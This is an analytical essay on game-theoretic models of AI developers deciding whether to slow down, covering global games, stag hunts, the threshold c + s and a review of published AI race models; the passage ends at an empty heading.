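# Global-games threshold models of AI developers deciding whether to slow down

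## The decision to slow down, written as a game

A global game is a model of coordination under uncertainty. Each player chooses between actions whose payoffs depend on what the other players do and on some fact about the world, and each player sees only a private, noisy signal of that fact. Economists use these models to study bank runs and currency crises, in which a depositor wants to withdraw, or a trader wants to sell, only if enough others do the same. The developers of the most capable AI systems face a similar decision. Each has imperfect evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development and must choose whether to slow down or continue at full speed, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. A global-games model can show how strong the evidence has to be before slowing down is in a developer's own interest.

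AI progress accelerates itself when AI systems do a growing part of the research that produces their successors, because better systems speed up the research and faster research yields better systems sooner. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), this process had begun by September 2026. The article appeared days after OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a possible next stage, which runs from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end of this stage, research is ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. A developer at full speed takes 18 months to complete it, about 15 for the first half of Gan's capability scale and about three for the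 second. Gan offers these figures as a scenario, not a forecast. The acceleration still matters to anyone thinking of slowing down, because much of the change comes at the end, when there is least time to respond.

The main reason to slow down is to gain that time. In Gan's model, danger rises with capability because stronger systems are more prone to act on aims nobody meant to give them and are harder to control. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, and a slower developer reaches each stage knowing more. With Gan's numbers, one extra year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay also adds some risk, because existing systems, which carry risks of their own, stay in use longer. Whether delay improves safety on balance therefore depends on how fast safety research lowers the danger, and in Gan's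 baseline it does so fast enough for delay to help.

A single developer cannot gain this time by slowing down alone. A catastrophe that begins at one company harms the others too, so a developer that slows down remains exposed to whatever its rivals build, and it may lose customers and its place at the front. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for a deliberate slowdown and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

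### Two developers, two choices

In a simple example, two identical developers each choose once, at the same time, whether to slow down or race. The acceleration state, θ (theta), is the true strength of AI's self-acceleration, measured by the damage each developer should expect if both race. The payoffs also depend on four other quantities.

- The gain from joint racing, g = 1, is what each developer earns from faster progress when both race.
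- The temptation, c = 2, is what a developer gains in position by racing while its rival slows.
- The cost of slowing alone, s = 4, is what a developer loses in position by slowing while its rival races.
- The unilateral share, q = 0.2, is the fraction of the damage that a single developer's slowdown averts.

If both slow, there is no damage and each gets 0, the baseline for the other outcomes. If only one slows, the remaining damage, (1 − q)θ, falls on both. In the illustrative numbers used here, a developer loses twice as much by falling behind as it gains by getting ahead. The table gives one developer's payoff in each outcome, first as a formula and then at four values of θ.

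| Outcome for a developer | Payoff | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 10 | θ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, rival slows | c − (1 − q)θ | 1.6 | 0.4 | −6 | −18 |
| It slows, rival races | g − s − (1 − q)θ | −3.4 | −4.6 | −11 | −23 |
| Both race | g − θ | 0.5 | −1 | −9 | −24 |

Suppose for now that both developers know θ exactly. If the rival slows, slowing beats racing by (1 − q)θ − c, or 0.8θ − 2, which is positive above θ = 2.5. If the rival races, slowing beats racing by qθ − s, or 0.2θ − 4, which is positive above θ = 20. A third boundary is θ = 1, above which the damage from joint racing exceeds the gain. These boundaries divide θ into four ranges, and the developers play a different game in each.

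### How the game changes as θ rises

Below 1 there is nothing to solve. Racing pays each developer more whatever the other does, and both prefer joint racing to joint slowing.

When θ is between 1 and 2.5, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both chosen the opposite. At θ = 2, each developer loses 1 if both race and gets 0 if both slow down. Racing still gives a higher payoff, by 0.4 if the rival slows down and by 3.6 if the rival races. Joint racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither developer would gain by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and that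 Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, where firms race once the market is large enough, even though they expect a loss from building it.

When θ is between 2.5 and 20, the game is a stag hunt. In the original story, hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the others will and a hare if they won't. Both (slow, slow) and (race, race) are now Nash equilibria, and both developers prefer the first. In the simplest version of the story, a hare is worth the same whatever the others do. Here, racing is worth more when the rival slows (−6 at θ = 10) than when the rival races (−9), but Brian Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt* extends the name to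 games with that feature.

When θ is above 20, slowing is best whatever the rival does. At θ = 25, for example, a developer that slows alone gets −23 but would get −24 by racing.

The AI race is thus a prisoner's dilemma in one range but not in the next. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expresses the boundary as a probability of catastrophe. A side that builds while the other pauses wins a prize W if its AI turns out safe and suffers a loss D if it does not, so building stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that point is 10 percent. It does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. The same holds in the example here, where the lower boundary, c/(1 − q), does not contain s. Fear of falling behind raises the upper boundary and so widens the range in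 which the game is a stag hunt, but it cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The most common argument against slowing down is that the other side won't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Axios quoted in September 2026, said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a prisoner's dilemma, China's choice wouldn't change the decision, because the United States would do better by racing even if China paused. In a stag hunt, expecting China to race is a good reason to race, but China may be racing because it expects the same of the United States.

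Race models built on quite different assumptions produce a similar sequence of equilibria as the danger rises. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed, and compare racing with a form of restraint they call pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if players must commit to always-safe or always-unsafe development, the only equilibrium is the unsafe one when the risk parameter is below 0.515 and the safe one when it is above 0.921. Both are equilibria in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states racing toward superintelligence and derives two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be for the leading state to pause,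 one if its rival also pauses and one if the rival keeps racing.

The models differ at the top of the scale. In the LessWrong essay's main model, a lone builder is as likely to cause catastrophe as two builders are, so a side that pauses alone averts nothing, and the game remains a stag hunt all the way up to certain catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the risk likewise depends only on the most advanced technology, and once it is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Both cases correspond to q = 0, which pushes the boundary s/q to infinity. Raising q to 0.4 in the example would bring that boundary down from 20 to 10 and move the lower boundary up from 2.5 to about 3.3. How much one developer can reduce the risk by slowing alone therefore determines whether any evidence, however alarming, could make slowing the right choice against a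 rival that is certain to race.

### Why the stag hunt needs a further theory

A developer that knows θ has a clear best choice when θ is outside the range from 2.5 to 20. Inside that range, the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to slow. At θ = 3, slowing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of its rival slowing is about 89 percent or more. At θ = 15, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. A developer needs less confidence in its rival when the danger is greater, but nothing so far determines how confident it should be, and the rival faces the same problem.

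Game theorists distinguish what everyone knows from common knowledge, which also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has privately heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think the others have not. Once one student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

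Even if both developers know that θ is 10, and each knows that the other knows it, joint slowing and joint racing both remain consistent with rational play. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, attribute this partly to the assumption of common knowledge itself, which lets players' beliefs and actions match perfectly in either outcome. In their view, economists adopted the assumption to keep models tractable.

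van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, dropped it. In their definition, chance draws the actual game from a whole class of possible games, and each player gets a noisy observation of the one drawn. The simplest case in Morris and Shin, which they take from that earlier work, has two investors and a project of uncertain quality θ. An investor who puts money in gets θ if the other does too and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. Above 1 investing is best regardless, below 0 staying out is, and in between both outcomes are equilibria. The AI example has the same layout, with 2.5 and 20 in place of 0 and 1.

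Each developer now gets its own reading x of θ, with some error. A developer that reads 3, with a typical error of 1, cannot rule out that θ is 2, a value at which racing is best whatever its rival does. It also cannot rule out that its rival has read 2, or that the rival suspects *it* of having read something lower still. These doubts start at the edges of the scale but also affect the best choice in the middle. Under fairly general conditions, the errors make the developers' joint behaviour predictable by leaving a single threshold, with each developer racing if its reading is below it and slowing down if its reading is above.

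### What researchers have published

As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to apply the full global-games method to AI developers, which would mean giving each developer a noisy private signal of the danger and deriving the resulting threshold. The closest is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the machine-learning conference ICML. It models two competing labs, each with a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs fear losing their position, they set their thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings don't produce a joint response. However, the abstract doesn't mention global games, and much of the paper is about whether a rival will believe a warning that it suspects is exaggerated.

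*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) also starts from private evidence. One laboratory learns whether its system has a dangerous capability and chooses whether to publish a warning. A rival then decides whether to speed up. Only the first laboratory has its own evidence, so the model does not give each laboratory a separate noisy signal of the same danger. In Gan and in both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the developers know how the hazard depends on their actions, so these models lack the uncertainty that a global game needs.

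Economists have proved general theorems about thresholds, mostly with investors or currency traders in mind, while models of the AI race specify payoffs but rarely include private signals. Estimating how strong the evidence must be before an AI developer should slow down requires combining the two. The theorems hold under their stated conditions, so the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the payoffs, and the unilateral share q is among the hardest of these to estimate.

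## Race models: does one developer's slowdown encourage another's?

Private evidence produces a single threshold only if slowing down becomes more attractive to one developer when its rival slows down too. Economists call such choices strategic complements. If a rival's slowdown makes slowing less attractive, the choices are strategic substitutes, and each developer would rather leave the slowing to the other. Published models of AI races differ on which case applies, mostly because their assumptions differ about who suffers from a disaster and how much one developer can do to prevent it.

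### The condition in the two-developer example

In the example with two identical developers, slowing beats racing by (1 − q)θ − c if the rival slows and by qθ − s if the rival races. The choices are complements when the first amount is larger than the second:

(1 − q)θ − c − (qθ − s) = (1 − 2q)θ + s − c > 0

With q = 0.2, c = 2 and s = 4, the left side is 0.6θ + 2, which is positive for any strength of self-acceleration.

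The term (1 − 2q)θ is the damage averted by the second developer to slow, (1 − q)θ, minus the damage averted by the first, qθ. If q is below one half, the second slowdown averts more damage than the first, as it would if one reckless developer were enough to cause a disaster. If q is above one half, the first slowdown averts more, which could happen if a developer left racing alone, with no rival close behind, took much more care.

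The term s − c reflects the developers' relative position in the race. A large cost of slowing alone makes their slowdowns more likely to be complements, because a developer that slows avoids this cost only if its rival slows too. A large temptation to race makes complementarity less likely, because a developer can get ahead by racing only if its rival slows.

If q is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the left side becomes 2 − 0.6θ, which is negative above about θ = 3.3. Slowing alone now beats racing above θ = 5, but joining a rival that has already slowed beats racing only above θ = 10. Between those values, each developer wants to slow if the other races and to race if the other slows, which game theorists call a game of chicken. At θ = 8, a developer that races while its rival slows gets 0.4 and the rival gets −4.6, while each would get −7 if both raced. The rival's slowdown has already removed four-fifths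 of the danger, and removing the rest isn't worth giving up the lead.

The condition can fail without changing any developer's choice. At q = 0.6, the left side is negative only above θ = 10, where slowing is already the best choice whatever the rival does. Free-riding occurs over some range of θ only when q exceeds s/(s + c), which means that in the example one developer would have to be able to avert more than two thirds of the damage by itself.

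### Races in which the winner's care decides the outcome

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presented an early formal model of how competition reduces safety. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

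Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level v, the laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below v − Δ, for an expected payoff of about v − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the laggard (1 − e)v, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore does better by overtaking when ev is greater than Δ, so the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, this limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Up to the limit, a leader that expects a more careful laggard can be more careful itself and still win, but any further caution gives the laggard a reason to overtake.

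*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models the race as a single choice by each of two countries between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, p. If either country accelerates, both incur a catastrophe penalty K.

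If its rival stays at baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − p)(A − B) and loses K. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds K, but if K exceeds the gain, joint restraint is also an equilibrium. For example, if arriving first is worth 100 (A), arriving second is worth 20 (B) and p is 30 percent, the gain is 16, so joint restraint is an equilibrium when K exceeds 16.

If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the loss K whatever it does, and loses another 16 by holding back. In the running example's terms, c and s are equal and q is zero, so the complementarity condition reduces to θ > 0 and always holds. But no K, however large, makes restraint the better choice against a rival certain to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on one country's acceleration creating the full risk, and that the game would change if two accelerating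 countries were more dangerous than one.

They also study a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries meanwhile earn returns on the AI they already have. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the countries earn more in the meantime if both hold back than if both race. If AGI is close, those returns matter little, and the outcome again depends mainly on whether K exceeds the gain from accelerating.

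In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a state can reduce the risk by pausing alone. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses carries no such risk and can still win, though less often. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, so C = 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. The table gives the values of C above which a state pauses, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with its lower setting for technological uncertainty. In the unequal pair, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and the laggard has 12 percent.

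| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader | At any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

The paper divides the possible outcomes into four "worlds". For equal states, racing is the only equilibrium when C is below 1.6 (Preemption), both racing and pausing are equilibria between 1.6 and 8.9 (Trust), and pausing is the only equilibrium above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). The unequal pair can also end up in Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. With these numbers, that happens when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, but the leader would have paused anyway.

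One of two equal states can cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12.3 percent by pausing alone. This corresponds to a q of about 0.18, close to the value in the running example, and the states' choices are complements. In an unequal race, the laggard's chance of winning falls from 12 to 3 percent if it pauses while the leader races, but rises to 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the leader's pause strengthens the laggard's reason to race when C is below about 2.5, although with stakes that low the laggard would race anyway.

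A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the two thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The upper threshold, however, depends on a generous definition of a pause as a careful programme that might still win the race. If a paused state could never win, its pause would avert nothing while its rival raced, so q would be zero and the upper threshold would disappear, as it does in the RAND model.

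### A disaster that costs everyone the same

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result: the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy. Two players watch the value V of AGI change over time and choose when to deploy it. Deployment costs I and turns out safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it turns out unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. In a winner-takes-all race, leading is better than following when

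πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving V > I/π. If I is 10 and π is 0.8, each player wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5. With D at 1,000, however, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy at an expected loss. The region widens as D grows. Doubling D, for example, raises the upper threshold to 512.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not stop the race.

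Evidence that failure is more *likely* does raise the point at which players deploy, from 12.5 to 25 at π = 0.4. It rises only because the prize has become less certain, and the harm to everyone still does not affect it.

The algebra is correct, but it covers only the case where the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of success, so a player that holds back prevents nothing. In the running example, this is the case of a racing rival and q = 0, where slowing lowers the developer's payoff by s at any θ. The inequality leaves out the possibility that both wait. If both can wait, the full damage counts in favour of waiting. Tan draws this distinction when comparing the model with RAND's. In RAND's model, countries choose before the race starts, while in Tan's the race is under way and a rival's acceleration is the default. The two results are compatible, and which applies depends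 on whether a developer thinks its rival might hold back.

Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this reading. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader need not fear losing the race and can weigh the full expected harm from a disaster. Tan expects monitoring to have the opposite effect closer to the finish, since a trailing developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys also changes the result, because it appears on only one side of the inequality and so does not cancel.

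Evidence of danger can even encourage racing if a developer considers itself more careful than its rival. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the gain from deploying first, equal to D times the difference between the developer's own chance of success and the rival's. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a difference of one percentage point adds 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The larger the disaster such a developer fears, the sooner it wants to deploy. In this case q is negative against a racing rival, because the developer believes that slowing alone would make things worse.

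Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race at an expected loss, but in their model one firm's slowdown can encourage others to slow down. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, gives much the same explanation for the racing as Tan does, which is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

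In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but make it more dangerous when there are many.

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's model, all players choose the same level of dangerous activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more reduces recklessness. The claim that a crowded field is more dangerous thus depends much more on modelling choices than does the claim that rivals tend to match each other's pace.

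### When a rival's release teaches something

A developer may also wait to learn from its rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe product causes an accident that costs its maker money, and the maker then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market if the other firm enters later. In this model, slowing down means delaying a release, which need not slow the research behind it.

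Suppose a product has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, a safe one earns 1 per period, and an accident costs 3. Releasing it early has an expected first-period payoff of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. If private tests are perfect, the only reason to release early is the later gain in market share, G. A firm that expects its rival to wait gains G − 0.2 by releasing early. If it expects its rival to release early too, it gains G − 0.1, because the firms split the market and the expected loss.

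Whether one firm releases early or waits, it thus encourages the other to do the same. If G is between 0.1 and 0.2, the firms may both release early or both wait, though they would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this range to a fear of missing out. If G is above 0.2, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. G is larger if the two products share underlying technology, because both are then more likely to be safe at once, which makes the firms more likely to compete for the same customers later.

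The result can reverse when tests are poor, so that one firm's waiting encourages the other to release early. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and private tests catch only 70 percent of unsafe products. A firm that waits for its rival's release then learns from it whether its own product is safe. If the early firm keeps 55 percent of the market and both periods count equally, a firm gains about 0.06 by releasing early when its rival waits and loses about 0.07 when its rival also releases early. One firm therefore releases early while the other waits. With the same probability of an accident and the same loss from one, tests would have to catch about 88 percent of unsafe products before the firms' choices became complements again, with each firm's waiting encouraging the other to wait.

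This is the clearest case of substitutes among these models, and it depends on failures that the rival can survive. The watching firm learns from the other's accident without being harmed by it. In Tan's model, the watching firm would suffer the catastrophe too, and there might be no later period to use what it learned. Free-riding is therefore a more serious concern for ordinary product failures and security flaws than for a loss of control that harms everyone.

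### The argument that pausing is dominated

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the strongest claim against restraint, which is that no rational player would pause, however dangerous it believed superintelligence to be. It argues that the usual ways of sustaining cooperation would fail. The first player to reach a decisive level of AI can end the competition, so the prospect of future cooperation cannot deter it from defecting. Its rivals may also not notice in time, because a secret project can look just like ordinary AI development or safety research until it succeeds.

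The essay then assumes these problems are solved and argues that pausing would still be "robustly dominated". It uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. An action's regret is how much less it yields than the best action would have in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. A player that pauses risks a rival secretly building superintelligence and gaining permanent control, while a player that cheats risks sanctions or a military strike if caught. The essay treats the value of sole control as enormous and the penalty for cheating as limited, so cheating has the smaller maximum regret.

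In game theory, however, a strategy is dominated only if another does at least as well whatever the rival does and better in at least one case. A large worst-case regret doesn't show that a strategy is dominated. The rule also gives a different answer once a disaster can hurt the player that races. In the running example at θ = 3, the largest regret is 3.4 for slowing and 0.4 for racing, so the rule picks racing. At θ = 10, it is 2 for slowing and 6 for racing, so the rule picks slowing. The choice switches at θ = c + s, or 6. If θ is uncertain, the worst case for racing is the highest value the player cannot rule out.

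A commenter on the essay similarly objected that the winners might be the AIs, with humanity extinct or permanently disempowered. In that case the defector would do worse than if it had kept to the pause, so it would have no reason to cheat. The commenter added that the risk should fall as people learn how to manage it, which is the point of a pause, and that limits on advanced chip factories and very large data centres would make cheating easier to detect.

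The essay's author conceded in reply that the model assumes the prize is worth having and that, if the winner might be devastated, the prize is "a lottery rather than a clear reward". The claim that racing is dominant then fails, because a lottery with a bad enough outcome is worth less than not racing. The author's other points still hold. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether a paused rival was using its computers for safety research or to get ahead, and the developers most willing to cheat would probably be the least careful. Both are reasons to doubt that a rival will really slow down, and in a stag hunt such doubts can be enough to make racing the better choice.

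### The models compared

| Model | How one player's restraint affects another's | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Complements, up to the limit set by the leader's margin | Safety costs speed, and only the winner's safety matters |
| Abraham and colleagues | Complements | One accelerating country brings the full risk |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Complements between equals; substitutes for a distant laggard when the cost of catastrophe is low | A state that pauses can still win |
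| Tan | Neither; the rival's restraint is not an option | The rival deploys if the player does not, and both suffer the same disaster |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Complements | Speed and safety compete for the same limited resources |
| Choi and colleagues | Complements with good private tests; substitutes with poor tests and similar products | A firm can watch a rival's accident without suffering from it |
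| *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* | Neither; cheating is the better choice throughout | Superintelligence benefits whoever builds it first |

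## How private, noisy evidence produces a single threshold

In the two-developer example, when θ is between 2.5 and 20, a developer's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will slow down. Its private, noisy reading of θ determines how confident it should be, because the reading is also evidence about what its rival has read. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, in games with two players and two choices, reasoning step by step from the extreme readings leaves only one pattern of behaviour as the noise vanishes.

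### Reasoning inward from both ends

Suppose each developer's reading equals θ plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and neither developer has any other information about θ. A developer that reads x expects its rival's reading to be near x, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 because both readings contain errors. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each developer calculates its payoffs as if θ equalled its own reading.

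A developer that reads more than 20 slows down regardless of what it expects its rival to do. A developer that reads 19 would lose 0.2 by slowing alone, so it would race if it were sure that its rival would race. But there is a 24 percent chance that the rival has read more than 20, and a 1.5 percent chance would be enough to make slowing worthwhile, so this developer slows down too. The same argument works down to a reading of about 17.5, where the chance that the rival has read more than 20 is only 4 percent, which is just enough. Each developer can work this out, so each knows that a rival reading more than 17.5 will slow down. That makes slowing the best choice down to a reading of 15.5, and the argument repeats from there.

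The reasoning also works upward from low readings. A developer that reads less than 2.5 races. One that reads 3 would slow down only if it were at least about 89 percent sure that its rival would too. But there is a 36 percent chance that the rival has read less than 2.5 and will race, so the developer races as well. The table shows the range of readings each argument covers after each round of reasoning.

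| Rounds of reasoning | Racing is best below | Slowing is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| No limit | 6 | 6 |

Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each boundary moves until it reaches a reading at which a developer would be indifferent between slowing and racing if its rival switched at that same reading. Only one reading has this property, so the two boundaries meet there.

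### Why the threshold is c + s

A developer whose reading is exactly at the threshold has no reason to think that its rival's reading is higher rather than lower. It therefore gives its rival a probability of one half of slowing down. For the developer to be indifferent, the average advantage of slowing must be zero:

½[(1 − q)θ − c] + ½[qθ − s] = 0

The solution is θ* = c + s, which is 2 + 4 = 6 in the example. The formula is exact only in the limit as the errors become negligible, because the payoffs depend on θ itself rather than on a developer's reading of it.

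Joint slowing becomes better for both developers at θ = 1 and becomes an equilibrium at θ = 2.5, but the threshold is well above both values. If θ is 5 and the errors are tiny, each developer knows it will lose almost exactly 4 if both race and nothing if both slow, yet both race. Morris and Shin find the same kind of loss in their investment example, where joint investment pays off at any quality above zero but the threshold is one half.

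The developers could try to avoid this loss by telling each other what they have read. Morris and Shin show that such announcements can produce the efficient outcome if a player that stays out does not benefit when the other goes in. In the AI example, however, a racing developer benefits when its rival slows down. At θ = 5, it gets −2 if the rival slows and −4 if the rival races. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, which gives its rival reason to doubt what it says.

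The unilateral share q does not appear in the formula. A developer's slowdown averts damage of (1 − q)θ if its rival slows and qθ if its rival races. When the two cases are equally likely, the average is θ/2 for any q. The gain from joint racing, g, does not appear either, because in this model a developer facing a racing rival receives g whether or not it slows down.

The value of q determines where the reasoning starts. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, moves the upper boundary from 20 to 40, but the argument still ends at 6. The argument applies as long as q is below two thirds. Above that value, free-riding replaces the stag hunt.

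### Risk dominance and the fear of falling behind

In their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed a rule that gives the same answer. They called one equilibrium risk dominant over another if, roughly, players would lose more by departing from it. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains that in a two-player game, the test multiplies the two players' losses from departing alone for each equilibrium and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. When the players are identical, comparing one player's losses is enough.

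At θ = 5, a developer loses 2 by abandoning joint slowing and 3 by abandoning joint racing, so joint racing is risk dominant. At θ = 10, the losses are 6 and 2, so joint slowing is risk dominant. Both losses equal 2.8 at θ = 6.

Harsanyi and Selten reached this point by assuming that players start out with a particular kind of uncertainty about each other, whereas Carlsson and van Damme derived the uncertainty from the noise in what players observe. Harsanyi and Selten also ranked risk dominance below payoff dominance, which picks the equilibrium everyone prefers. Under payoff dominance, the developers would slow down as soon as θ passed 2.5.

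Van Damme and Carlsson argue against that rule with the example of a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet but costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people would do best if both accepted, but accepting makes sense only for someone who is at least 90 percent sure that the other will accept. A developer with a reading just above 2.5 is in a similar position, since it would gain very little from slowing together and lose about 3.5 by slowing alone.

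The formula also implies that two developers may fail to slow down even if neither has much wish to get ahead, as long as each is afraid of being left behind. If the loss from slowing alone, s, rises from 4 to 6, the threshold rises from 6 to 8. Joint slowing still becomes an equilibrium at 2.5, so the range in which developers could slow down together but instead race widens from 3.5 to 5.5. Raising the temptation c by the same amount, from 2 to 4, would also move the threshold to 8, but joint slowing would then become an equilibrium only when θ reached 5.

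### When no evidence would make a developer slow alone

The downward argument requires a dominance region at the top, meaning some readings at which a developer would slow down even if it were certain that its rival would race. These readings can be very unlikely, but they must be possible. If q is zero, as in the RAND model, no such readings exist.

When q is zero, the upward argument still makes racing the only reasonable choice at readings below 6. Above 6, the developers may either slow down at every reading or race at every reading, because a developer that expects its rival always to race can only lose by slowing. In this case, private evidence explains why developers race when the danger is moderate, but it does not guarantee that they will slow down when the danger is extreme.

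A very small q can cause the same problem if a developer's losses are capped. If the worst possible catastrophe corresponds to θ = 100, q must be above 4 percent for the dominance region to exist. Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, points out that dominance regions may also be missing when the payoffs result from earlier decisions. For example, a developer that has borrowed heavily on the promise of staying ahead has raised its own s, so the region starts at a higher θ.

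A rival that might slow down on principle could restore the region. Suppose q is zero, but each developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival will slow at very high readings whatever anyone else does. Slowing then has an expected advantage of 0.1(θ − 2) − 0.9 × 4, even if the rival is otherwise certain to race. This is positive above θ = 38, so the downward argument can start there. A few developers with a credible reputation for caution could thus influence others that would not slow on principle.

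Common knowledge can remove a dominance region. If both developers learned publicly that θ was at most 15, always racing would become an equilibrium again, even if both had privately read 14. Public proof that θ was at least 3 would make always slowing an equilibrium. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a policymaker who defends a regime against attack. A costly defence makes it common knowledge that the regime is not too weak. This removes the range in which people would attack whatever others did, and many equilibria return.

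The argument also requires the incentive to act to move in only one direction as the evidence changes. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) studies traders attacking a currency that a large investor can secretly defend. The defence is worthwhile only when the currency is neither hopeless nor safe, so it reduces the traders' chance of success most at intermediate levels of currency strength. One worked example has exactly three equilibrium thresholds, even though every signal is private. A government that might quietly restrain a racing developer, but only at intermediate levels of danger, could create the same problem in the model of AI developers.

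### Almost-common knowledge

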